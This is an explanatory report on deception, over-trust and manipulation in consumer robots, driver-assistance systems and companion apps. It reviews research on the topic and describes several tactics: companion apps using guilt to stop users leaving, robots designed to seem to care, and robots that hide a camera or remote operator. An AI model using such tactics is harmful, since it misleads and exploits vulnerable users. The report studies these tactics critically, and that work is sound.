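# Deception and over-trust in consumer robots, self-driving vehicle interfaces and virtual assistants

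## The products and the key terms

Consumer machines can mislead people in very different ways. A driver whose car steers well on the motorway may stop watching the road. Someone who uses a companion app (a chatbot sold as a friend, partner or confidant) may type goodbye, get a pleading reply, and stay. The driver's mistake is over-trust, because he relies on the car to do a job it cannot do reliably enough alone. The app's reply is manipulation, because it plays on the user's guilt instead of giving her a reason to stay. A clearer warning might help the driver, but it would probably do little for the app user, who may already know that she is talking to software.

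Crash investigators have examined collisions in which drivers relied too heavily on Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examines 1,200 replies from companion apps to farewell messages and sorts the manipulative ones by tactic.

### What the products require of their users

Home robots include vacuum cleaners, robotic toys and pets, and humanoid machines meant for housework. They move around the home, often have a camera and a microphone, and work alone much of the time, so owners have to judge beforehand what the robots can safely do near children or stairs. Owners may also have to work out who is in control, because some robots that appear to act by themselves are under remote operation, meaning that a person elsewhere controls them.

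Virtual assistants, which unlike robots and cars do not move, include voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri, and companion apps. Users of a voice assistant have to know which answers need checking, but a single spoken answer gives them little to compare it with. People who use a companion app spend time with it and confide in it, and they have to remember that the replies come from software.

For cars, an industry standard from the engineering body SAE International sets out the user's duties by sorting driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. The most important distinction is between Level 2 and driverless operation. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed together while the driver supervises at all times. According to the SAE chart in PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from a public education campaign, the person at the wheel is still driving "even if your feet are off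 the pedals and you are not steering". *Levels of Automation*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, summarizes the driver's role as "You drive, you monitor." At Level 3 the system drives, but the person must take over on request. At Level 4 the system does all the driving within a limited service area and needs no human to take over, so the person inside is a passenger.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) falls on the supervised side of that line, although "Full Self-Driving" suggests otherwise. Tesla warns in *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, a page of the owner's manual, that the feature does not make the car autonomous. According to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026), drivers using the version that Tesla began to release in November 2026 must still watch the road at all times. Waymo's robotaxis fall on the driverless side. Electrek reported that they had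 started operating in Las Vegas with no human at the wheel, and Waymo reports more than 270 million fully autonomous miles through June 2026. People in either car see the steering wheel turn by itself, but a person in the Tesla's driver's seat must supervise the driving, while a Waymo passenger does not have to.

It is doubtful how much the levels help ordinary drivers understand this. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) examined how end users, manufacturers and policymakers use the SAE scheme. Buyers consider the levels when they choose a car, but the study found a gap between the clarity the scheme provides and what its audiences understand. It also concluded that a clearly better scheme would be hard to write.

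### Deception, over-trust and manipulation

Deception means causing a false belief. Whether it also requires an intention to mislead is disputed, but in this report the term includes unintentional deception unless otherwise stated. In *Overtrusting robots*, Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues also use this broad sense and argue that robot deception can result from negligence alone, when designers don't account for anthropomorphism, which is people's tendency to attribute feeling, intention or understanding to a machine.

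Over-trust means relying on a system to do what it cannot do, or relying on it more than its reliability warrants. Aroyo and colleagues cite a narrower definition by the roboticist Alan Wagner and his colleagues, in which a person over-trusts a robot when they misunderstand the risk because they underestimate the chance of a mistake, the loss that would follow, or both. Those errors need different remedies. A driver may know how bad a crash would be but wrongly think it will never happen. Someone who asks a voice assistant about a medicine may expect an occasional wrong answer without realizing how much harm it could do.

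Manipulation means steering someone's choice by exploiting emotion or bias instead of giving reasons.

These often occur together, but each can occur without the others. Suppose a company shows a robot folding laundry at a trade fair while a hidden engineer steers it. This is deception alone. The visitors leave with a false belief about what the robot can do by itself, but nobody has relied on the robot, and if the company is only showing off, it hasn't pushed anyone into a choice.

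Now take a driver who has read the manual, knows that his car occasionally misses a stopped lorry, and answers messages on his phone anyway because the journey is dull. No one has given him a false belief or worked on his emotions, yet he relies on the car more than its reliability warrants. (On Wagner's definition he would count as reckless instead, since he understands the risk. The definition by reliance is the more useful one for crashes, where investigators can often establish what a driver did and can only guess at what he thought.)

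A companion app can manipulate a user without deceiving her or causing over-trust. For example, it might truthfully tell her as she leaves that she will lose a sixty-day streak of conversations if she does not come back tomorrow. She believes nothing false and does not depend on the app for anything important. The message works because she dislikes losing something she has built up. Designers call this a dark pattern, an interface that pushes users towards actions they would not otherwise choose.

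Aroyo and colleagues give the example of a robot built to seem empathetic so that its owner will respond in a certain way. This design combines deception with manipulation. If the owner then follows the robot's medical advice, the case also involves over-trust.

### Calibrated trust, misuse and disuse

Most research on over-trust borrows its vocabulary from studies of pilots, ships' crews and plant operators. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed that work and defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour that trust guides but does not fully determine. Workload, self-confidence and lack of time also affect it, so a tired driver may rely on a system he partly distrusts.

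Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See show this on a graph with the system's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, overtrust above it and distrust below. Because trust can be right on average but wrong in particular cases, Lee and See also define resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. When it is poor, a large drop in capability hardly changes a person's trust. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the product as a whole. For example, trust has low specificity when someone believes what a voice assistant says about drug interactions because it has always set timers correctly.

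Lee and See also distinguish trust based on a system's performance, on how it works, and on its purpose. A new owner has not yet seen the system perform. In one experiment they describe, operators began with high trust based only on a written description of the automation's purpose. A product's name and advertising could have the same effect on a buyer before the first use.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named the two extremes of behaviour misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to failures of monitoring, and disuse is neglect or underuse of it. Lee and See give cases of both. Pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 failed to take over even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Operators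 in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits. Kraus et al. (2019) point out in *The more you know* that drivers who distrust capable automation keep control themselves and forgo its benefits.

In this literature, the term "misuse" does not blame the user. Lee and See apply it to people who inadvertently violate a system's assumptions. Lawyers use a related term, "foreseeable misuse", for improper use that a maker could have expected from the way it designed or described the product. Parasuraman and Riley also hold makers partly responsible. They use "automation abuse" to describe designers and managers automating a task without due regard for how this will affect human performance, and they note that it can promote both misuse and disuse.

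"Humans and Automation: Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse" traces disuse, the underuse of automation, mostly to false alarms, which become more common when designers ignore how rare the danger is. This applies to driver monitoring, the sensors and warnings that check whether a driver is paying attention. Tesla says in its manual that its monitoring may warn attentive drivers and miss inattentive ones. Needless warnings encourage drivers to ignore the system. Drivers may also assume they are safe when the system fails to warn them, though Tesla tells them that the absence of a warning does not make it safe to stop paying attention.

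So more trust is not always better. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) argue this about consumer technology generally in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, and treat the answer "I trust it completely" as a possible sign of a problem.

### How trust can outrun reliability: an invented example

The figures in this example are invented. A car's assistance system makes one dangerous error per 1,000 trips, at random, and a commuter uses it for ten trips a week. He watches closely at first. After about ten weeks and 100 trips without an error, he decides the system works and stops watching.

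The chance of 100 trips in a row without an error is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.905. Of 1,000 such commuters, about 905 therefore reach full reliance without having seen an error. On average, their first error comes another 1,000 trips later, after nearly two years, when they are no longer watching for one.

The commuter's evidence was much weaker than it felt. At the usual 95% confidence level, 100 clean trips rule out only error rates above about 3%, or one trip in 34. He would need about 3,000 clean trips, nearly six years of commuting, to show by experience alone that the rate is no worse than one in 1,000. He also couldn't easily tell a good system from a far better one. If an update cut the error rate from one in 1,000 trips to one in 25,000, 996 commuters in 1,000 would have a clean first 100 trips, up from 905.

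Tesla engineer Phil Duan claimed that version 15 of Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is 25 times safer than version 14, but said the difference is hard to notice on any single drive and shows only over millions of miles. No one has independently audited Tesla's safety figures, but his point about single drives holds whether or not the 25-fold figure is right.

The risk added by the commuter's inattention depends on how many errors he would otherwise have caught. Suppose the system makes an error once in 1,000 trips, and he catches 95% of errors when he is watching and 20% when he is not. He then misses an error once in 20,000 trips when watching and once in 1,250 when not, or sixteen times as often. Even if the maker halves the system's error rate, the commuter will still miss errors eight times as often when inattentive as he did when he watched the old version.

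Some evidence supports the example's assumption that a clean record makes people stop watching. Lee and See report that operators may monitor automation less when they trust it highly, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. They also describe experiments in which people with other tasks missed failures of reliable automation, while people who only had to monitor it caught almost all of them. The result held for experienced pilots and for infrequent faults. In another study, people detected failures better after ten minutes of manual control.

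The same review found that trust tends to follow a system's worst behaviour, so one alarming error can push a user from misuse towards disuse. It also found that checking less often can be rational, because checking takes attention and failures may be rare. An error rate of one in 1,000 would justify full reliance on a voice assistant that plays music, but not on a car's driving system, where an error could do much more harm.

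### Grades of harm and kinds of evidence

Claims about these products range from deaths that investigators have documented to fears about devices not yet on sale, so this report sorts them into three grades. A recorded harm is harm to actual users that an investigation, a ruling or reliable reporting has documented. A demonstrated effect is a change in belief or behaviour that a study has shown, without documented harm in ordinary use. A predicted harm is one that someone argues is likely but that nobody has recorded or demonstrated. The grades reflect only how well a claim is documented, so a predicted harm may be more serious than any recorded one.

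Tesla's new dashboard display illustrates the grades. Version 15 replaces the computer graphics on the centre screen with a realistic generated video of the car's surroundings. Lee and See cite an experiment on target detection in which more realistic images raised people's trust and made them rely more on the system's cues. That effect was demonstrated in a different task, so the claim that the new display will lead drivers to watch the road less is a prediction. A crash that investigators traced to the display would be a recorded harm.

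Each claim's grade depends on the kind of evidence behind it. Conceptual arguments can settle what would count as deception or manipulation, but not how often either happens. An experiment can establish that a design changes what people believe or do, at least for the participants and setting involved. Surveys record what people say they believe, which reveals a misconception only when someone compares the answers with what the product can do. A crash investigation can establish what one driver and one car did and why the crash happened, but not how often other drivers behave the same way. An incident report, if accurate, shows that something happened at least once. Product tests show what a device or app does under the tester's conditions, but not how many users encounter the same behaviour. A legal ruling establishes what a court or regulator found under its own standard of proof, and that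 finding may depend on what a company said about its product rather than on whether anyone was harmed.

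## Arguments about whether a design can deceive

Some care homes and hospitals give people with dementia a robotic baby harp seal called Paro to stroke and talk to. The academic Erika Kerruish describes its large dark eyes, long lashes and thick white fur. It raises its head at the sound of its name, coos when caressed and squawks when held too tightly. Its makers wanted to comfort people with something like a pet, not to convince anyone it was a live seal. Whether it deceives its users anyway depends on what deception requires. The same question applies to a vacuum cleaner with a cheerful voice and an app that types "I missed you".

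### Whether deception needs intent

Sorell and Draper (2017), in *Second thoughts about privacy, safety and deception*, hold that a robot's design deceives only if someone intentionally creates the false belief that the robot is a real person or animal. They argue that Paro involves no deception, because it can comfort people without anyone trying to make them think it is a real seal.

Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, reject both halves of this test and focus on the person deceived instead of the deceiver. In their view, deception occurs whenever a robot's appearance and behaviour lead someone to believe falsely that it is sentient, understands them or cares about them. By this definition, the robot seal Paro deceives a patient who knows it runs on batteries but thinks it has grown fond of her, but not a patient who enjoys its fur without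 holding any such belief.

Their supporting examples come from outside robotics. The viceroy butterfly has the markings of the monarch, which birds recognise as inedible, and the resemblance fools them although evolution has no intentions. Some carers give people with dementia ordinary baby dolls from a toy shop. Many of these people come to believe that the doll is a real baby, although the toymaker never intended this. They try to feed it, and some even give up their own bed so that it can sleep.

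Under a definition this broad, a coat on a door deceives anyone who mistakes it for a burglar, though it would be odd to accuse the coat's maker of deception. Sharkey and Sharkey can accept such cases because they condemn deception only when it harms individuals or society, whatever the designer intended. They assign responsibility partly by foresight, using the philosopher Andreas Matthias's idea of a deception that is "foreseen but not intended". For example, a company that makes a robot pet to amuse children should expect some of them to think it is alive. This standard is close to the legal idea of foreseeable misuse. Sorell and Draper, by contrast, condemn only a deceiver who wants to manipulate someone for his own ends.

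The butterfly example also points to a practical weakness in requiring intent. Suppose a company tests twenty farewell messages and keeps the one that holds users longest, without asking why it works. If it works because users believe they have hurt the app's feelings, the company profits from a false belief that nobody on its staff planned, and an investigator who had to prove intent would find no evidence of it.

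### Danaher's types of robotic deception

Danaher's definition of robot deception in *Robot Betrayal* (2020) requires a purpose but not conscious intent. He says a robot deceives when it gives a signal, through speech, looks or behaviour, that violates the expectations people normally attach to such signals, and when this serves an ulterior purpose, either the robot's own or that of a third party such as the manufacturer. This definition excludes the coat on the door and probably the toy-shop doll, but it includes the farewell message.

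He then sorts deceptions by what the signal is about:

- External state deception concerns the world outside the robot. A medical robot might give a patient a misleading picture of his health to tempt him into treatment he does not need. Danaher thinks the rules for a dishonest human should apply here too.
- Superficial state deception suggests a capacity or inner state that the robot lacks. Critics would put a robot's whimper of pain here.
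- Hidden state deception conceals a capacity that the robot has. Danaher takes his example from Kaminsky and colleagues, who imagine a robot that turns its eyes away from someone while a concealed camera goes on recording.

Researchers have since tried scenarios of all three types on users, according to AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie* (2024).

Danaher argues that most supposed cases of superficial state deception are not deception. A woman can judge whether her partner loves her only by what he does, even though he knows his love from the inside. We also do not doubt the feelings of people who behave normally but lack much of the usual brain tissue. Danaher concludes that behaviour is the best evidence anyone has of another person's feelings, and he sees no good reason to hold robots to a stricter standard. If a robot acts completely and consistently as though it cares, its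 user is entitled to treat the care as genuine. He calls this position ethical behaviourism and presents it as a claim about evidence that leaves open what robots really feel. The sociologist Sherry Turkle takes the opposite view, that "simulated love is never love".

Few current products would pass Danaher's test, since few behave as completely and consistently as it requires. Danaher says that a robot which shows affection at some times and acts against its user's interests at others may be a false friend. A companion app that professes love all evening and then uses guilt to keep a tired user awake would therefore fail. The comparison to people also has a weakness, because a robot's engineers may know that its whimper is a recording triggered by a pressure sensor, and nobody has that kind of evidence about a partner or a dog.

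Danaher considers hiding a robot's capacities the most serious type of deception and calls it betrayal. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) explains its seriousness by its effect on people's behaviour. People who believe the robot has looked away may let their guard down while the camera is still recording, whereas wrongly believing that painted eyes can see them will at most make them too careful.

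That contrast doesn't always hold. Berzuk and colleagues object that an exaggerated impression of a robot's abilities can lead people to over-trust it. Suppose a parent leaves a toddler near the stairs because a home robot seems to be watching. The robot conceals nothing, but the toddler is in danger only because the robot appears to have an ability it lacks.

A remotely operated home robot that appears to act on its own both suggests a skill it does not have and conceals that a stranger can see into the house. Danaher recommends asking, for any robot, whose motives its signals serve.

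### Illusions that several people create

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2018) compares such illusions to a magic show that designers, users and devices perform together, and thinks it is a mistake to look for the deception in the machine alone. Spectators may know it is a trick and enjoy it anyway. Sharkey and Sharkey accept this for an audience that knows something about robotics, but think it is less likely to be true of young children or older people with cognitive limitations.

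In dementia care, staff can also help create the illusion that a robot is alive. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 26 studies with 558 participants. Thirteen studies reported how carers or researchers talked about the robot during sessions. In five, they kept up the illusion, for example by telling a patient that Paro liked him and was looking right at him. In eight, they explained that the robot was a machine or stayed neutral. Some studies included both approaches.

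In one study, staff treated a robot baby called Hiro as a human infant and asked a resident to look after "this baby". This comes close to meeting even Sorell and Draper's test, since the staff deliberately invited the resident to believe the robot was a real baby. But the staff did the deceiving, and they could have avoided it by introducing the robot differently, without changing the robot itself.

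Natale, in *Digital media and the banalization of deception*, uses the term "banal deception" for mechanisms that people do not usually think of as deceptive but that are integral to their experience of media. This differs from phishing, where an attacker imitates a trusted source to get money or card details. Umbrello and Natale place deception on a continuum from banal to strong, according to how far a system's humanlike presentation misleads people about what it is. A voice assistant with a warm voice and a first name would be near the banal end, and software that passes for a human caller would be near the strong end. Unlike a yes-or-no definition, the continuum allows for degrees of deception, but it does not establish how much is acceptable in a design.

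### Four levels of anthropomorphic deception

*Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) sorts systems into levels by what they "claim", meaning what their designers make them display or say about themselves. The levels are based on three properties: humanlikeness, agency (acting independently towards a goal) and selfhood (having feelings and a lasting identity). Each property presupposes the one before it.

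| Level | What the design presents | Typical wording | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: none | No humanlikeness or agency | None | Cleaning, delivery, search and rescue |
| 1: transparent | Humanlikeness, with reminders that it is a machine | "I am just a robot" | Most products |
| 2: implicit | Humanlikeness and agency, left uncorrected | "I believe in you! Keep going!" | Coaching or children's learning, with a strong reason |
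| 3: explicit | Humanlikeness, agency and selfhood | "I will miss you if you die" | Rare cases, such as preventing a suicide |

An ordinary robot vacuum is at level 0, even if its owner gives it a name, because nothing in the design encourages this. If the manufacturer programs it to say "I love to vacuum!", it is at level 3, because the sentence presents the robot as having a self that can love. Adding a line to remind the owner that robots cannot love would lower it to level 1.

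A voice assistant is harder to place. Its humanlike voice rules out level 0, and level 1 requires it to make clear that it is only a machine. Most assistants in ordinary use probably belong at level 2, because they say "I" and don't correct any impression that they have a mind. Babel and colleagues consider the companion app Replika clearly level 3 because it tells users that it loves and misses them. They think its makers should have to justify this, but leave open whether relief from loneliness outweighs the risks of attachment and addiction.

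The boundaries between levels are not always sharp. In one experiment, a small humanoid robot told participants how many jelly beans "my computer vision system" had counted. The word "my" suggests agency, which points to level 2, but Babel and colleagues note that the sentence also reminds people of the machinery, which points to level 1. The framework also does not settle the dispute over intent, because it defines deception as a deliberate act but counts humanlike design as deceptive even when the designer did not intend to mislead.

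The levels also grade what a product displays rather than what its users believe, so they cannot show which users it misleads. Paro, for example, cannot speak, so it can never give the spoken reminder that would put it at level 1. The patient has to hear the truth from staff, if at all.

### The case for allowing some deception

Few people object to every placebo or white lie, and defenders of social robots argue that some of the robots' illusions are just as innocent. Sharkey and Sharkey themselves cite evidence that Paro can improve the health and well-being of vulnerable users. They also consider show robots harmless fun that may attract future engineers. Babel and colleagues suggest that a child may learn more from a reading robot that says "I learn so much when you read to me!" In *Ethics of Robotic Deception* (Technology and Society, 2018), the roboticist Ronald Arkin gives the example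 of a robot that calms a panicking person during a rescue, though he does not endorse robotic deception in general.

Some defenders deny that these comforts depend on false beliefs. Damiano and Dumouchel, whose work Danaher discusses, argue that people respond to a robot's emotional cues automatically, without first concluding that it has feelings. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, by contrast, holds that an imaginary relationship with a robot violates a duty to see the world as it is.

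The evidence of comfort is too weak to support the argument that depends on it. Most of the studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed described better moods or less loneliness, but only nine quantified these changes. Some studies found significant gains in pleasure or alertness, but in the three that reported better well-being, the improvement was not statistically significant.

The arguments from comfort, play and learning are also strongest for people who could see through the illusion if they chose to. A child with a reading robot may not be able to. Babel and colleagues call this the "Santa Claus AI" problem, since somebody has to decide when and how to tell the child that the system is not a person. Carli and Najjar (2023), in *Reconsidering Deception in Social Robotics*, propose using people's vulnerability to decide how much deception to allow. That seems right for a toy but gives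 an awkward result for Paro, because the patients it might comfort most are often the least able to recognise the illusion.

One answer, from Babel and colleagues, is to require explicit consent from the user or a guardian at every level, obtained through a conversation about aims, methods and risks instead of a clause in a user agreement. Berzuk and colleagues doubt that this can fully work with social robots. People can have the information without understanding it, like a patient who consents to "tissue removal" without realising that the surgeon will remove a whole organ. Even people who understand may react as if they did not. Viewers grow attached to film characters they know are invented, and a robot also has movement and a face, which people respond to socially from infancy.

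Berzuk and colleagues accept that every social robot will differ somewhat from the impression it gives. They want designers to be as open as possible about the difference, and to limit it to things that matter little to a person's decision to use the robot. They also compare manufacturers to bars, which owe drunk customers a legal duty of care because they profit from selling something that impairs judgment. The analogy draws mainly on Canadian law, and they cite no court that has applied it to robots.

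Sharkey and Sharkey doubt that constantly reminding people that a robot is a machine would prevent attachment, and fear that it could spoil the relief an anxious patient gets from a robot pet. Babel and colleagues reply that the effect of such reminders depends on the product. A scheduling assistant loses nothing by being open about what it is, but a robot teacher or therapeutic companion might lose something.

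### What people with dementia appeared to believe

Some participants in the studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed behaved as if the robot were alive. When the robot baby Hiro cried, a woman with severe dementia tried to undress it, apparently to check its nappy, and another participant said, "I can't breastfeed him." A care-home resident enjoyed feeding a robot cat. In another study, people became distressed when the cat meowed because they thought it was asking for something they could not provide.

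Reactions to Paro were often mixed. One patient called it a friendly little seal and said "I love you", then pointed out its batteries and added, "He's not dead yet." In another study, people with mild dementia knew that Paro was a robot but chose to treat it as a real seal. A person's view could also change from day to day. One participant sometimes saw a robot cat as a machine and sometimes as a real cat, influenced by its purring and breathing. Carers in another study said that most residents knew their robot pets were not real animals but that these residents often changed their minds when the robots moved.

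Both sides of the dispute over intent have trouble with these cases, because each asks whether a person holds a false belief, and many of these patients seem to have held one only some of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest a different test, based on the psychological distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slower reflection. On their account, a person is deceived when they have a quick impression that the robot is alive and do not correct it on reflection, which excludes anyone who knowingly plays along.

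The distinction is sensible but hard for an observer to apply. One woman sitting with a furry robot called LOVOT rocked her leg as people do with a baby. She may have been pretending, remembering her own children or making a mistake, and the rocking would look the same in each case. Most of the accounts came from carers and researchers, and none of the 26 studies reported a debriefing, in which someone could have asked participants what they had believed.

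The review can show that some people appeared to take a robot for a living thing, but not how often this happens, and better definitions would not change that. Sharkey and Sharkey judge deception by its effects, so their verdict on any product depends on facts they do not have. They admit, for instance, that their fears about children who grow up with robot companions are speculative.

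## Experiments on trust in faulty and persuasive robots

It is easier to observe whether people follow a robot down a corridor than whether they believe it is fond of them. Experimenters have therefore built robots that make mistakes, ask for strange favours or give people flattering attention, and counted how many people go along with them. Such studies cannot show how people act when their lives are at risk, because ethics boards allow only staged danger.

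### A robot guide in a smoky corridor

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, tested whether people would follow a robot in an apparent fire after watching it make mistakes. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. The team recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, without telling them the study's real purpose. Each volunteer followed a brightly coloured robot, labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" and steered by a hidden researcher, to a conference room. The robot led some volunteers straight there, but with others it first entered the wrong room and circled twice.

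The volunteer then closed the conference room door, filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which was now lit with red LEDs and pointing with white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. The doorway the volunteer had used to enter the building was in another direction and had exit signs.

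All 26 participants in the main study followed the robot, including the half who had seen it make mistakes minutes earlier. The other 16 volunteers took part in small follow-up studies with more obvious failures. In one, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. In another, it pointed during the emergency towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Some people still went where it pointed, and most did not take the safe way out.

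Robinette said in R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) that 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot's instructions, two waited beside it for more, and three left through the marked exit. In *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018) put the number who followed or stood by the robot at 40, one more than in the earlier count. In both counts, everyone who walked away was in the follow-up studies.

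In the main study, all thirteen people who saw the robot fail later followed it. Although the sample is small, this result rules out, at the 95% confidence level, a true rate of following below about 79% for similar people in the same situation. It does not prove that the robot's earlier mistakes had no effect. If they had put off 15% of people, there would still have been about a one in eight chance that all thirteen would follow.

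### The same team's simulations

The result surprised the researchers because their simulations had suggested the opposite. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) reports two experiments with workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants used arrow keys to find their way out of a virtual office in two rounds, and chose before each round whether to have a robot guide them. In the first round, the robot led them straight to the exit, wandered before finding it, or took them to a corner with no exit and stopped.

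In one experiment, researchers asked 129 participants to imagine an emergency that they would survive only by getting out in time. About half of those a robot guided badly in the first round refused its help in the second, compared with 3% of those it guided well. Reported trust fell by 53% after bad guidance. It made no significant difference whether the robot had wandered or led people to a dead end.

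If people in the real corridor had been as ready to abandon a faulty robot, the chance of all thirteen following it would have been about one in 8,000. The team had also run a simulation much closer to the real experiment, in which the robot took a roundabout route to a meeting room before an emergency began. In that simulation, too, far fewer people trusted the robot afterwards.

The other maze experiment offered 106 participants a bonus of up to $1 for a quick exit, with no pretence of an emergency. Reported trust again fell by 53% after bad guidance, but 70% of participants kept using the bad guide, compared with 83% who kept using the good one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some participants said that poor help was better than none, and others were curious to see what the robot would do. In this version 85% chose the robot for the first round, compared with 70%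 in the emergency version.

Even the emergency result may overstate how well people respond to a robot's mistakes, because the researchers chose failures that participants would notice. In pilot tests, they discarded several failures that participants recognised too slowly or not at all. One robot searched the whole maze except the exit's location, and some participants followed it for more than 15 minutes.

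### Obedience, apparent safety and the unnoticed exit

One objection to the corridor experiment is that the volunteers knew they were in a study. Wagner and colleagues report that several dismissed the danger as part of the experiment, and that others saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. The experimenters had also asked everyone to follow the same robot a few minutes earlier, so the volunteers may have been obeying the staff more than trusting the robot.

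Some of the evidence counts against this. People followed the robot whether or not they said the emergency had seemed realistic. They also followed it after an experimenter had announced that it was broken. That announcement should have removed any impression that the staff vouched for the robot, although volunteers might have assumed someone had since repaired it. A feeling of safety can't explain the whole result either, because participants in the online emergency were in no danger and half of them still abandoned a robot that had failed them.

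Another difference between the two settings may matter more. The online study asked participants whether they wanted the robot's help, but nobody asked the volunteers in the corridor. Many of them said afterwards that they had not noticed the exit sign and had looked almost only at the robot. Wagner and colleagues accept that people who saw no alternative may not have decided to trust the robot at all. When asked about trust, 81% said that following the robot meant they trusted it. The researchers interpret this as participants reasoning backwards from what they had just done.

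The best remedy depends on why the volunteers followed the robot. Robinette's proposal that robots should tell people when not to trust them makes sense if the volunteers overestimated the robot. If its lights and waving arms distracted them from the exit sign, warning them about its reliability might help less than having the robot point out the sign.

Volunteers may also have thought that the robot's getting lost on the way to a meeting room had little to do with whether it knew the fire exits, although most remembered the mistake. *Effects of Task-Dependent Robot Errors on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2019), a pilot study with only nine participants, offers slight support for this idea. Trust tended to be higher when the robot had failed at an unrelated task.

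Repeating the corridor experiment with better controls would be difficult. In *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), the same research group calls an in-person emergency experiment "a daunting task", says the experiment left many factors unexplored, and describes a virtual-reality substitute it was building. The presence of other people is one factor that could change the result. Volunteers in the corridor met the robot alone, but in simulations reported in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023), people often followed the crowd despite the robot's suggestions.

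*Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) nevertheless argues that robots should keep out of evacuees' way instead of leading them, because people might blindly follow a malfunctioning robot. It also cites legal and ethical concerns.

### A locked dormitory and some odd requests

According to Wagner and colleagues, Booth and colleagues (2017) placed a robot outside the locked doors of a student dormitory, where it asked passers-by to help it get in. These people had not volunteered and did not know they were being studied. Groups let the robot in about 70% of the time. When the researchers disguised it as a food delivery robot, people on their own let it in about 80% of the time. Fifteen participants identified the robot as a possible bomb threat, but thirteen of them still let it in.

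This design is less open than any staged evacuation to the objection that people are obeying an experimenter. The objection that the situation seems safe still partly applies, because people may assume that nothing terrible will happen at a dormitory door. Comparing the two main percentages also doesn't isolate the effect of the disguise, since one is for groups without it and the other is for individuals with it.

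A student who lets the robot into the building does not need it to do anything well, so her behaviour is compliance rather than over-trust. Wagner and colleagues similarly write that people may defer to a robot without trusting it. The danger here is that whoever controls the robot gains access to a locked building.

Laboratory studies have found that people comply with even strange requests from robots. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (2015), Salem, Lakatos and colleagues had participants interact with a home companion robot that either worked correctly or made errors. The robot then made several unusual requests. The errors significantly changed how participants perceived the robot, but according to Wagner and colleagues, participants who had seen the errors still carried out an odd request. Because they were taking part in an experiment, they had good reason to think the requests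 were harmless.

Robinette and colleagues noticed that this conflicted with their emergency maze, where half the participants stopped using the robot after a single failure. They suggested that the simulated threat to survival may have made people more careful. They also pointed out that their robot was only on a screen, while Salem's was in the room. The corridor experiment favours the second explanation, because people followed a physical robot despite an apparent threat to survival.

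An experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues, which Wagner and colleagues also describe, tested physical presence more directly. Participants were willing to throw books in the trash when a robot in the same room told them to, but not when the robot told them to over a video link from another room. Obedience to the researchers could explain why participants threw away books, but it does not easily explain why the robot's location mattered. If the effect holds outside the laboratory, a home robot could have more influence over its owner than an app that gives the same advice.

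In these experiments, errors changed people's opinions of the robots more consistently than they changed how people behaved, which fits Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance.

### Trust gained through attention and apologies

In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (human-robot interaction), Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025) asked whether a robot could make up for poor performance by paying attention to people. Eighty undergraduates each took turns with a robotic dog to search an outdoor area for cubes that held the key to a code. A hidden researcher controlled the dog, which reliably found useful cubes for some students and found only one for others. The researchers also varied how attentive it was. The attentive dog followed students during their turns, did a "happy dance" when they found a useful cube and lowered its head when they did not. The inattentive dog kept its distance and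 ignored how they were doing.

The students then solved nine visual puzzles by choosing which shape completed a pattern. For each puzzle, the dog stood next to its suggested answer before the student chose. It was right on the first three, which were easy, and wrong on five of the remaining six. The researchers counted how often students chose the dog's wrong answer.

Among students whose dog had searched badly, those with an attentive dog copied its wrong answers more often than those with an inattentive one, and about as often as students whose dog had searched well. The evidence from the puzzles is only moderately strong, with a p-value of 0.035 for the combined effect of competence and attention and 0.05 for the comparison between the two incompetent dogs. The trust questionnaire showed the same pattern much more clearly. In interviews, 68% of students with the incompetent but attentive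 dog expressed high trust in its abilities, compared with 30% of those with the incompetent, inattentive one. One student trusted the dog "because it made me feel that I could count on it".

Obedience does not easily explain this difference, because all four groups received the same instructions and the researchers warned everyone before each task that the dog was still in training and might make mistakes. However, the instructions required students to wait for the dog's suggestion, which may have increased copying in every group. Students also faced no penalty for a wrong answer. With 80 students across four groups, the lack of a significant difference between the attentive incompetent dog and the competent ones does not prove that people trusted them equally.

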